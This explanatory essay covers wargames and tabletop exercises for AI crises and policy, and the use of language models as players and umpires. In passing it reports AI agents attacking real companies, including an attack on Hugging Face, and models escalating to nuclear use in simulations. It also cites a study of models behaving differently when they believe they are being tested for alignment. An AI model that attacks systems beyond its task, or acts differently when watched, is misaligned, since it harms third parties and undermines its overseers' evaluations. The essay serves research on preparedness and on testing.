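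Officials have also faced a real situation similar to the second turn of Two Moonshots. According to unnamed insiders in Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), the preview and staged release of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed senior officials around the clock for days. Anthropic wasn't claiming to have built AGI, but officials similarly had to judge what a private company's model could do and how quickly they needed to act.

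In a survey released in September, dozens of current and former officials put the chance of losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). RAND's designers therefore seem to have chosen realistic problems for officials to practise. It is much harder to tell whether practising helped, because that would require comparing participants to similar officials who didn't take part.

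Senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been practising for a revolt by the public and Washington after a catastrophic AI event, according to an Axios report summarised in Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026). If officials and executives rehearsed a crisis together, the officials could ask for access to a model and hear a real company's answer.

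## Exercises that test an organisation's plan

The officials in RAND's games work out a response during the meeting. A company or campaign group often already has a plan, and can use an exercise to find out what would make it fail.

### Playing a plan until it breaks

Suppose an animal-welfare group plans to organise a strike among an AI company's engineers to stop the company from selling its technology to factory farms. Before anyone sees a scenario, the group writes the plan on one page, with dates and the names of the people responsible. Without that page, players may improvise a better strategy during the game and later remember it as their original plan.

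The group then lists what has to be true for the plan to work: enough engineers join, the company needs them, and the government stays out of the dispute. The people who wrote the plan carry it out. Others play the company, the government and a competitor, pursuing those parties' interests and looking for weak points in the plan. The facilitator adds events that no player controls, such as a recession.

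When an assumption fails, the group stops and writes down why, and whether there was any warning. If the company replaces the strikers with AI, the group might decide to strike two years earlier and demand a signed contract. The group then plays again from the beginning. The company's player has to be free to respond differently, or the group will only learn how to beat one move. Planners can also test a plan against written scenarios, as the health ministry did, but these have no opposing player to look for weaknesses such as a loophole in the contract.

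*On the desperate search for high-stakes action-guidance in TAIxAnimals* argues that planners who want a strategy that works in every AI future cannot find one, and that looking for one may do harm. If they find a future in which their plan backfires, they will feel pressure to invent a reason it would still help. Knowing which assumptions the plan needs lets them compare it with alternatives and notice when it has stopped making sense. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, has a course in which students identify the assumptions behind current advocacy strategies and judge those strategies across several AI scenarios. It has also tried a similar exercise as a game.

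### The Warsaw exercise

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played a three-hour wargame in Warsaw before a conference. According to *AGI Animals Wargame*, Sentient Futures chose people who might influence the movement's direction and gave them roles that matched their expertise. Players worked in pairs as governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, advocates, funders and the media. They received a preparation packet beforehand and a set of probability cards at the table.

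The game's scenario began in January 2029, with a Vance administration in Washington. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for managing caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. In the first of the four rounds, the US government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. It also refused to import Golden Wing chicken, so American producers built their own version of the system. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI. The United States and China agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement collapsed, and by the last round they were close to a world war.

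Several of the movement's usual tactics failed. The organisers didn't publish a list of assumptions, so the middle column of the table is a reconstruction.

| Tactic | What it seems to have assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mass campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa | Shoppers would put animal welfare ahead of price | Cheap, plentiful chicken won |
| A strike by vegan employees of an AI company | The company couldn't do without them | It worked briefly, but after AGI arrived the US government ordered the company to fire them |
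| Agreeing measures of chicken welfare with producers | Producers would act on the measures voluntarily | The work lost momentum without laws or commitments from retailers |
| Relying on large donors and charitable status | Both would last | Funders stopped supporting rights groups, and the government froze or revoked some groups' status |

The movement did better in other areas. Welfare and rights groups had formed a coalition early on, which helped them when the money ran out. Alternative proteins gained ground in most places outside the United States because governments saw them as a way to secure their food supply. China offered to sell Europe cage-free chicken after EU regulations kept Golden Wing products out. This trade rule achieved more for the chickens than the African campaigns did. Newly rich employees of AI companies gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars.

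The donations are weak evidence, because the people playing the AI companies were animal-movement leaders. The failed campaigns are more informative, since these players had good reason to want them to succeed. But the game may have been biased against slow tactics. One participant noted that normal movement strategies "didn't have time to play out". AGI arrived after two rounds, so a campaign that needs ten years of work could hardly have succeeded.

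The exercise changed some participants' views. One concluded that the movement should ask what would work in the next five years instead of what had worked in the past ten. One participant called the animal organisations "woefully underprepared" and doubted that anyone had worked out a strategy before playing. The organisers recommended preparing for sudden donations, recruiting people who lose their jobs to AI, building relationships with AI companies, and making arguments about food security. They didn't report that any group had revised its plan and tested it again. They had run two earlier games, but the changes they made between games were to the rules and scenario rather than to a strategy.

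A participant was struck that both games about animals had ended in escalation between the United States and China. Both used rules adapted from the AI Futures exercise, so their similar endings are weak evidence of how likely such a conflict is. The organisers warned that the results were limited by the players' ability to think like their characters. If they ran another game, they would make players devote more of their actions to animals and fewer to the AI race.

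The two readers who commented on the write-up only praised it. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay about animal advocacy in general, raises a serious objection. It argues that factory farming could not plausibly persist alongside transformative AI. If that is right, the last two rounds in Warsaw tested plans for a world that won't exist. The first two are easier to defend because they were set before AGI arrived. A new version could end when AGI arrives, with an assessment of what the movement had secured by then.

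### Exercises inside AI companies

Maria Curi of Axios reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026) that AI executives are rehearsing for a public revolt. According to Curi, they think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi on the record that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of scenarios, and that it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. The statement doesn't mention a revolt, and Anthropic declined to comment. The rest of the account depends largely on unnamed insiders.

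Retelling the story in Futurism, Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, calls the exercises "Pentagon-style" war games, but Curi mentioned the Pentagon only to point out that such planning is common. OpenAI's description would fit an ordinary tabletop discussion. Neither article mentions anyone playing an opponent or reports what the companies learned.

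Curi reports some of the planners' assumptions. They expect Democrats to try to shut down AI quickly after a disaster but to struggle, because Congress may not understand the technology, the economy depends heavily on AI construction, and people can already download open models. The companies are mainly trying to educate members of Congress now, to influence the laws that politicians turn to later.

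This strategy seems to assume that legislators will still listen to the companies after a disaster. Congress might not be slow to act, either. A Democratic aide reminded Curi that the parties had cooperated during COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis. A company could test its plan by asking a former senator to play the leader of a furious Congress who has an hour to write a bill and refuses to take the company's calls.

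### HAIWIRE, an exercise for a small team

A team with half an hour and no budget can start with HAIWIRE, an open-source card game from IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Players run an organisation whose AI has caused harm. Under IQT Labs' *HAIWIRE Short Play Rules*, they draw an incident card and discuss their response for about two minutes. They then draw two to four injects, depending on the incident card's colour. For each inject, they have two minutes to update their response before rolling a ten-sided die. One incident takes 12 to 15 minutes.

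The deck from IQT Labs has 20 incidents, based on real cases, and 40 injects, which are complications added during play. In one incident, the players' company sells a medical algorithm that is making deadly recommendations around the world. The players might then learn that most of the computer logs from the time have vanished, that their insurance lapsed long ago, or that a non-disclosure agreement with two suppliers covers the technology they are investigating. A real team would quickly find out whether any of its players know where its logs are or when its insurance expires.

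The die is less useful. A response fails on a roll of 1 to 7, however good it is, and only a 10 resolves the incident completely. A group with four injects has about a one-in-three chance of rolling a 10 before the cards run out, not counting the four lucky injects that end the incident by themselves. Rolling the die teaches players to cope with setbacks but doesn't test their plan. The longer version of the rules makes the die optional. A team testing its own plan should probably leave it out and have someone who didn't write the plan argue that each response would fail.

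In groups of five or more, one player can act as the "Conscience of the Community" and judge how well the others prevented harm. The role is useful because a company team under pressure may spend all its time protecting the company. HAIWIRE needs players who know the organisation, although Hogan and Brennen have also had a language model play it.

Teams can also use their own emergency plan in an exercise, as players do in the cybersecurity game described in *Rolls & Responders Game Manual*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). For AI, *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends writing a short-term containment plan before deploying any system. Finding out why an AI system failed can take weeks, and the organisation needs to know what to do with it in the meantime. The medical company might switch the algorithm off everywhere, or keep it running with a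 doctor checking each recommendation. If the players start by arguing about who can make that choice, they have found a gap in the plan.

IAPP's *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) describes a longer exercise, a three-and-a-half-hour workshop in which small teams manage a company's rogue AI as the situation unfolds.

### Finding the gaps between organisations

A company that runs an exercise alone has to guess how everyone else would behave. The medical company's staff might assume that a supplier would waive the non-disclosure agreement in an emergency. If the supplier's lawyer takes part, the staff may learn that a waiver takes a week. A hospital manager might admit that the hospital doesn't record which patients received the algorithm's advice.

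Organisers need to define such gaps precisely. Lucas, in *Thoughts*, praises CISA's first AI exercise but calls "information sharing" too broad a problem. Lucas would ask what specific data or insight each party lacks, because the answer also shows what that party would gain by taking part. The hospital, for instance, may need a list of affected patients within an hour, while the company needs to know what happened to them.

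Joint exercises can bring in people who rarely plan together. In May and June 2024, the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, held five exercises on how institutions would respond to an authoritarian president. The 175 participants included former governors, generals, union leaders, clergy and business executives from across the political spectrum. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* calls for similar exercises with the people who would make decisions about advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise about AGI and China, in which players representing the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government, among others, struggled with conflicting priorities and institutional blind spots.

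Each gap that an exercise reveals needs an owner with the authority to act, a deadline, and a way to check the result. Otherwise, everyone may assume that someone else will fix it. The Security Gator's *IR Tabletop-in-a-Box*, a free kit for one-hour cybersecurity exercises, includes a register in which "three gaps get three owners and three dates". Three is a sensible limit, since few people will work through a long list. To check the result, organisers can hold a second exercise, as CISA did with its draft playbook.

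The Warsaw organisers published recommendations without saying who should carry them out or by when. They could have asked one group's finance director to find out by December how long the group could pay its staff without charitable status, then replayed the round in which the government took that status away.

### When the sponsor protects the plan

In the summer of 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that Congress had ordered. It involved 13,500 personnel and combined live troops with computer simulations. US Joint Forces Command used it to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that American forces with better information could defeat an enemy quickly. The American team, Blue, had 350 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the 90-person enemy team, Red. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, quotes the head of the command promising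 "free play" in which Red could win.

Blue sent an ultimatum demanding surrender, so Van Riper attacked first. Missiles and speedboats full of explosives overwhelmed the American fleet. By Zenko's count, 19 ships sank, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper said it was over in five or ten minutes.

The controllers refloated the ships because the live troops were available for only 36 hours and couldn't practise their part of the invasion if the exercise stopped. But the controllers also forbade Red to shoot at troop transports and made it put its air defences where Blue could easily destroy them. Van Riper stepped down as commander after six days.

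Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), gives more examples. Blue didn't have enough forces to attack four islands, so the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender. When Blue couldn't find Red's commander, the controllers scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

Restarting the exercise after the first attack was reasonable. Blue's commander said everyone had learned from the defeat, and he later set up at least 20 red teams, groups that look for weaknesses in their own side's plans. The serious failure was that officials then announced the exercise had validated every major concept. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". But Zenko points out that the same report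 acknowledges that the controllers restricted Red until they had scripted the ending, guaranteeing a Blue victory.

Van Riper already distrusted the concepts and had set out to expose their weaknesses, so his word alone would not be enough, but the command's admission largely settles the matter. His fuller account took much longer to become public. A researcher requested his report in 2013, and the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

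An AI company could easily make the same mistake. If the player acting as a thief copies the company's model in the first turn, the organisers may want to restart so that everyone can practise the later stages. They should first record that the security plan failed, and treat what follows as a separate game with different rules.

A sponsor can also protect a plan by giving it a weak opponent. In an exercise the year before Millennium Challenge, the controllers told Van Riper that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the American commander had never known where they were. In a company, the person playing the hacker may work for the plan's author, so an outsider with a few days to prepare will usually try harder to break the plan.

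Organisers can make the opposite mistake and choose a scenario so harsh that no plan could succeed. With a world war approaching, as in Warsaw, a good campaign and a bad one may look equally useless. Organisers could also test the same plan in a world without the threat of war, and compare both results with what happens if the movement does nothing. A plan that makes no difference in either world needs replacing, while one that fails only as war approaches may just need a fallback.

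## Language models as players, umpires and scenario writers

An organisation that wants to test its plan in several scenarios may soon run out of willing players. Language models can play every part, including the facilitator's, and repeat the exercise hundreds of times. Designers can then change one assumption and see how the outcome changes, as long as the outcome doesn't depend mainly on quirks of the model.

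### How a game runs without people

In 2024 Hogan and Brennen released Snow Globe, a free program for text-only exercises in which players can attempt anything. The organiser writes an opening situation and gives each player a role prompt, a short description of who they are and what they want. The program keeps a running history of everything that has happened.

Each turn, the program sends every player's model the history, its role prompt and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" The models answer in free text without seeing each other's plans. To represent a team, several models answer separately and one of them merges the answers. Another model, acting as umpire, reads all the plans and writes an account of what happens over the next period, such as a month. The program adds this to the history, and the next turn begins.

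In the imagined 2029 game, the model playing China would get its own history, which leaves out the American company's secret. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that a model would reliably keep a secret when told to. Separate histories largely avoid this problem, because a model can't reveal a secret it hasn't read.

The umpire also has to supply events that no player planned, as the Committee on Nature did in RAND's political game. Hogan and Brennen got their umpire to do this by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to its instructions. The umpire's most common mistakes were repeating itself from turn to turn and inventing plans that the players hadn't made. An organiser can catch invented plans by comparing each account with the players' written orders.

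In Snow Globe's version of HAIWIRE, a single model stands in for the whole group and responds to the incident and each inject. A full game takes less than a minute on an ordinary graphics card, while a small group of people may need 20 minutes or more. The model gives sensible general answers, but its game won't reveal that nobody in the company knows where the logs are. Finding problems like that is the main reason for a real team to play.

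Hogan and Brennen also simulated a crisis between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, that wanted the same province. They told each leader either to avoid war at all costs or to pursue the country's aims even if that meant war. War broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two peaceful leaders, 4 of 20 when only Crimsonia's leader was warlike, and 14 of 20 when both were. The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be chance. The jump to 14 is clearer, but the warlike prompts explicitly mentioned starting a war, so it mostly shows that the models followed their instructions.

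### How models compare with people

The best-known early comparison of language models with human players used a Taiwan crisis scenario that 214 national security experts had played. Lamparth and colleagues found considerable agreement between the models and the experts, but also significant differences. The models were more aggressive overall and poorly reflected the players' different backgrounds.

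Another early study put five models in charge of invented nations. All five escalated, sometimes as far as nuclear weapons, and it was hard to predict when they would. According to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), the worst escalation came from the only model that had not been trained on human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings to teach a model which answers to prefer. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the two studies are now mainly of historical interest.

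*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) is a more recent comparison and closer to the subject of AI races. Models play companies that can move faster by neglecting safety, and a program calculates each company's progress, prizes and setbacks. The models followed more extreme policies than people did, and people's choices varied more.

This is a problem for anyone hoping to replace a room of players with copies of one model. Twenty copies may all make much the same choice, so the exercise may lack the player who would see a third option or refuse to race. Even if the models' average matches that of people, the models may have reached it differently. A model can also submit a valid move after losing track of the score.

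Some designs make the lack of variety worse. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) prompts one model to choose actions for five governments, with three decisions per government in each of two rounds. No government can surprise another, because the same model plays them all in the same conversation. A written scenario has the same weakness. Using separate conversations or models from different developers would help.

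Models may also favour some countries over others. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a study based on United Nations Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. If an organiser has no expert on Beijing and asks a model to play the Chinese government, the result may therefore be another Western view of China.

### Where escalation comes from

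Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models played against each other and against themselves in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action, and then chose its actual action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time.

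The models chose from 30 described options, each with a numerical value hidden from them. Complete surrender had a value of −95, returning all forces to where they started 0, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres 1,000.

In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached 450 or higher. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Games reached 1,000 three times. Gemini chose that option deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 picked a lower option and a rule that simulates accidents moved it up.

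Payne describes the 95 per cent as tactical nuclear use. But two of the options above 450 are a threat against cities and a final warning, so the figure may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

The rules also gave the models strong reasons to escalate. The side that chose the higher-numbered action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and a big enough gain won the game. The models weren't shown the numbers, but they could see what each side had done in earlier turns and who had gained ground. Threats against cities had their full effect only if either side had already reached 450 on the scale of actions. Launching everything counted as mutual destruction only if both sides did it in the same turn.

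The scenarios also gave players who believed the briefings and wanted to win little reason to make concessions. In one, both leaders were told, "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." In another, they were told they would lose their allies if they backed down.

Even so, the rules can't explain everything, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. In the scenario about allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond warnings that they might use nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini went as far as threatening cities and finished in 16 turns. Payne ran each pairing only once per scenario, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the contrast is large.

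Deadlines seem to matter too. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against other models but 75 per cent of those with a deadline, in which it was far more willing to escalate. Payne suspects that training on human feedback had made the model reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame that reluctance. But the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios, so separating the two effects would require running the same scenario with and without a deadline.

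In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result from a similar crisis. They had models play Red and Blue, nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute, and let them set their own goals and attempt anything. The models made some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

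This suggests the goal mattered more than the weapons. League and Dawson caution that they ran each version only a few times, and that their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, by allowing free-text moves and self-chosen goals. They also don't name the models or say who ruled on the moves.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes the models' escalation to their training data. Nuclear strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials usually express their doubts in private. This explanation is plausible, but a general bias from training can't by itself explain why Red and Blue found a way out of the crisis until Red got a new goal.

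The language of a prompt can also affect a model's decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), whose title goes on to suggest asking in Japanese, isolates this effect by scripting nine rounds of rising tension and letting the model decide only the tenth. The history is the same every time, so a different choice must come from the language or from chance. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) examines how a model may judge war differently when it thinks researchers are testing its values.

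The evidence best fits a combination of causes. Goals, deadlines and scoring can make escalation attractive, and models differ in how readily they respond to these pressures. The influence of training data is harder to test, because researchers can't easily retrain a leading model on more peaceful books. No people played Payne's game, so we don't know whether they would have been more restrained than the models. People rarely used nuclear weapons in the Cold War games at MIT, but those games had very different rules.

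League and Dawson propose running one fixed version of a model in one scenario while varying whether it chooses from a menu and whether it receives a goal. Testing these four combinations under two umpires, one that rewards the more escalatory action and one that judges each plan on its merits, would make eight conditions. Running each 50 times would take 400 games. If the model escalated only under the first umpire, earlier studies would have measured the scoring rule more than the models.

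### When a model decides what happens

A model umpire can change a game without anyone noticing. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) studied this using an exercise about the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Seven parties, including the lab, its investigators and a regulator, followed a fixed script and made 378 attempts over nine games. They gave each attempt a chance of success, with reasons for and against. The umpire turned these into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die decided whether the attempt succeeded. Epstein kept the attempts and rolls the same, so any change in outcome came from the umpire.

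In one version, the rulebook calculated a target, which the umpire could adjust. When Epstein ran the same umpire again, about 3 per cent of outcomes changed with Opus 5 and 6 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another version, the umpire set the target from scratch, and the figures rose to 16 and 14 per cent. With 42 attempts per game, that means one to three outcomes changed when the rulebook supplied a target and roughly six when it didn't.

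A panel of four models disagreed with the rulebook on 40 attempts, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, so it would not have revealed how many rulings changed. But which attempts succeed matters a great deal in a story about whether investigators get access to a lab. One of the exercise's published findings depended on only 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed every time Epstein reran an umpire.

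Epstein measured consistency, not accuracy, and an umpire that always starts from bad odds may be consistently wrong. The scripted players also couldn't react to a changed ruling. In a live game, a regulator who unexpectedly wins a vote in the second turn will act differently in the third, so small disagreements between umpires could grow.

### Whether the results predict anything

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, had people act out real conflicts and compared their decisions with what happened. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment with language models as players. A fair test would be difficult because the models may have read about Green's conflicts and how they ended. League and Dawson saw signs of this in some Napoleonic wargames, in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

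A fairer test would use disputes that began after the developers finished training the model. Researchers would run the game and record its result before the real dispute ended. They would also ask the same model for a direct forecast, to see whether the role-play added anything.

There also appears to be no such test for AI governance. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares models with people in an idealised race, not with decisions that real companies have made. The parties in Epstein's exercise are more realistic, but they followed a script in the games Epstein analysed. For now, if an AI treaty fails in 700 of 1,000 simulated games, that doesn't mean it has a 70 per cent chance of failing in reality.

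Running more games narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct a model's bias. Suppose a model breaks a treaty in 60 per cent of games, while real governments in that position would break it 20 per cent of the time. A thousand games would give an estimate of about 60 per cent, with a margin of error of 3 points, and that estimate would still be 40 points too high.

### What models are good for

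Panda and Reddie accept that games between models can teach us about models but doubt that they reveal much about how people would fight a war. League and Dawson reply that people will increasingly make wartime decisions with AI advice, so a realistic exercise may need to include the AI. Their argument is especially convincing for exercises about AI. If a real president would ask a model for advice, the player in that role should be able to do the same, ideally with a model the government uses.

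A model could also play the AI in a scenario, and a program can run many copies of it at once. But the model may act out a villain from its training data, or behave well because its developer trained it to. The organisers should treat its behaviour as one way the AI might act, and try other ways too.

Speed is the clearest advantage. League and Dawson say that models can play hundreds of games in hours, while people would need months to play dozens. Designers can therefore look for mistakes in the rules before people play. If China wins 95 of 100 trial runs of a new game about an AI race, the designers should check whether its budget is too large. The models' lack of realism as diplomats matters little for this purpose.

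However, speed can make a model a worse stand-in for a leader. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people in a crisis sometimes need to slow down so that tempers can cool. Cohen adds that human players, like real decision-makers, bring grudges, friendships and bad memories to a game, and doubts that models will ever play as a professional would. That doubt may be too strong given how fast models are improving, but nobody has yet shown that models can reproduce those human traits reliably.

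Models are also useful for solo practice. In Snow Globe, a person can play against a model or take advice from a staff of models with different roles. Someone about to facilitate the 2029 game for the first time could run it alone beforehand and find questions they can't yet answer, such as what happens if the president calls the press.

### Dividing the work between people and models

*Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes casual games from serious ones, which experts use to explore the strategic consequences of decisions. In 2026 Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl, two members of that team, argued that no game played by language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence outsiders can check, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

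This is a sensible standard when a simulated result will go to a minister. The organisers should at least be able to provide the exact model versions, prompts, histories and rulings, and show that the result holds when the model and umpire are changed. The standard would be excessive for a model that only suggests names for imaginary companies. For most exercises, organisers can match the checks to the task.

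| Task for the model | What a person still does | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the scenario and injects | Decides what the game is about and what to leave out | An expert goes through the technical claims and looks for events that are too convenient |
| Prepare answers to players' likely questions | Approves each answer before players see it | Compare the answers with the scenario and each other |
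| Play a missing party | Plays every party whose decisions the exercise is meant to study | Try a second model, and show the moves to someone who knows that party |
| Suggest rulings | Makes the final decision and defends it to the players | Start from fixed odds, record the reasons, and rerun a sample |
| Play hundreds of trial games | Chooses which ones to study | Change the goals, wording, model and umpire one at a time |
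| Sort notes and transcripts | Decides what the group learned and signs the report | Trace each pattern to the original words, and read some of the notes in full |

Any model that takes part should also run without internet access or other tools it doesn't need. Otherwise, a model told to play a hacker might attack a real company, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

According to Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), the hardest work often comes before the game, when someone has to find out what the sponsor really wants to know and persuade busy people to attend. During play, a person may notice that a player has gone quiet because their boss is sitting next to them, while a transcript would show only the silence. A person also has to write down the moves that the group dismisses with "that would never happen", since one of them may be the most useful part of the day.

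Checking takes time as well. A model can write 40 injects in a minute, and all of them may sound plausible, but an expert could need an afternoon to find the three that are technically impossible. Turn Zero also raises the concern that junior designers will no longer learn by writing bad scenarios themselves. They could keep up the skill by writing the first version by hand and only then comparing it with the model's.

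## Drawing findings and probabilities from a played exercise

Suppose the 2029 game ends with the FBI holding the company's model, the company's best engineers on a plane to London, and Chinese forces on alert. The organisers should keep the players in the room for another hour, even if they are tired and would rather talk over a drink, because by the next morning they will have forgotten much of what they thought during play.

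### The hour after play

Players first spend five minutes writing down what they think the other teams knew and wanted, because they will find it hard to remember what they believed once they have heard the truth. The facilitator then reveals the hidden facts, and each team reads out its secret orders. For example, the president's player has written that China had probably stolen the model by the second turn, but the Chinese team says it knew nothing about the model until news of the raid reached Beijing.

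Everyone then answers a few more questions, alone and in writing. Which decision changed the game most? What else did your team consider, and why did you reject it? Which ruling was wrong? What would the real party have done differently? If the discussion started first, a senior or talkative player would offer an explanation and the others would adjust theirs to fit.

Discussion is still worth having. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found that, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, people in teams made more accurate forecasts than people working alone. Organisers can collect a second set of answers after the discussion and keep both sets.

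The group then works backwards from the ending. China went on alert because of the raid, the president ordered the raid fearing a theft, and that fear came from a line in the briefing about Chinese hackers. For each step, the organisers ask whether it would have happened with different players, different rules or a different facilitator.

| Observation | What the notes show | Where it came from |
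|---|---|---|
| The president's team never tried to find out what China knew | Two of its three players wrote that asking would give the secret away | The players |
| The raid succeeded | The FBI needed a 7 and rolled a 7 | The rules |
| Beijing heard about the raid the same day | The facilitator thought the news would leak | The facilitator |
| The company lied about how strong its model was | Its role sheet said that disclosure would ruin it | The players and the role sheet |

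The team's failure to investigate may be a finding about how people behave, but it comes from only three people at one table. The successful raid and the leak help explain the ending, but they aren't evidence of how governments behave. To learn more about the lie, the organisers could give another player a role sheet that penalises honesty less.

Organisers can only fill in the middle column if someone took notes during play. For each decision, the notes should include the time, what the team knew, its reasons, the options it rejected and who disagreed. Rejected options are the easiest to lose because they have no effect on the story. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a war game about a Russian drilling platform near Svalbard, in which the organisers recorded everything the human and AI players produced. A record like this preserves the decisions,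 but written orders don't always include the reasons.

Spoken conversation can be hard to record in full. SIGNAL, the nuclear escalation game with an unlabelled map, has a board version and an online version. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) reports that notetakers can miss important spoken exchanges in the board version, while the online version logs every action and chat message.

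Facilitators should complete the form before anyone goes home, because a week later they will probably remember an invasion and forget the quiet turn in which two teams nearly agreed to inspections. Missing forms cause a bigger problem. Intelligence Rising's facilitators completed forms for only 17 of their 43 games. If all 17 mentioned a broken treaty, the share of all games with one could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent, based on the forms alone, since the other 26 games have none. Memory can narrow that range, but people remember dramatic games better than dull ones.

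### How little a few games show

All four groups that played RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario wanted to counterattack the rogue AI agents, but four groups are too few to show that nearly all similar groups would. If only 40 per cent of similar groups wanted to counterattack, four in a row would still do so 2.6 per cent of the time (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026). The usual 95 per cent interval excludes only values that would make the result rarer than 2.5 per cent, so the interval for the share of similar groups runs from about 40 to 100 per cent. Its lower limit would reach 90 per cent only after about 35 groups in a row had made the same choice.

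Even this assumes that the groups were independent. Groups that share a facilitator or a briefing, or whose players work together, may agree for reasons unrelated to the question. If four such groups provide only as much information as two independent ones, the lower limit falls to 16 per cent, and if they provide only as much as one, to 2.5 per cent. Organisers rarely know how strong this effect is, but they can at least publish who ran each game and where the players came from.

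Andrew Reddie, one of SIGNAL's designers, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that researchers can't draw meaningful conclusions by combining results from different wargames, such as one about Vietnam and one about Korea. They have to run the same game many times.

### Changing one thing at a time

Letchford and colleagues explain how to turn a wargame into an experiment. The researchers randomly assign players to versions of the game that differ in one way. They keep their own contact with players to a minimum and include moves that could contradict their hypothesis as well as moves that could support it.

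SIGNAL's designers used this approach to study smaller, more specialised nuclear weapons. Strategists have argued since the 1950s about whether these weapons make nuclear war more likely. Real cases can't settle the argument because, as Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* points out, only one country has ever used nuclear weapons in war, at a time when no other country had any.

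*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed 425 online games with 1,275 players. Each game had three invented countries, two with nuclear weapons, and was meant to last five rounds. Players scored points for building towns and bases, gathering resources and holding territory. In 209 games, the nuclear powers had only large weapons, which each destroyed six spaces on the map. In the other 216, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroyed one space and another that disabled infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. The rules determined every result, so no facilitator could influence it.

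The odds of nuclear use were 2 per cent higher with the extra weapons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the 95 per cent interval implied by the published figures runs from a one-third fall in the odds to a rise of more than half, so even 425 games could rule out only fairly large effects.

Players also knew which round was the last, so they could use nuclear weapons in it without fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum excluded that round, the extra weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 24 per cent, though the increase could still be due to chance. The final turn of Intelligence Rising creates a similar problem.

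The same figures imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of the games, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points. That is unusually precise for a wargame, but it isn't the probability that a rivalry between two real nuclear powers would end in nuclear war. The players included university volunteers and people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for online work. They were competing for points and destroying only cities on a game map.

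The comparison between the two versions is more useful than the overall rate, because whatever made the players so willing to use nuclear weapons was present in both. The comparison still may not apply to real leaders. A president who wants to avoid killing civilians might be tempted to use a low-yield weapon, but civilian deaths matter little to someone playing for points.

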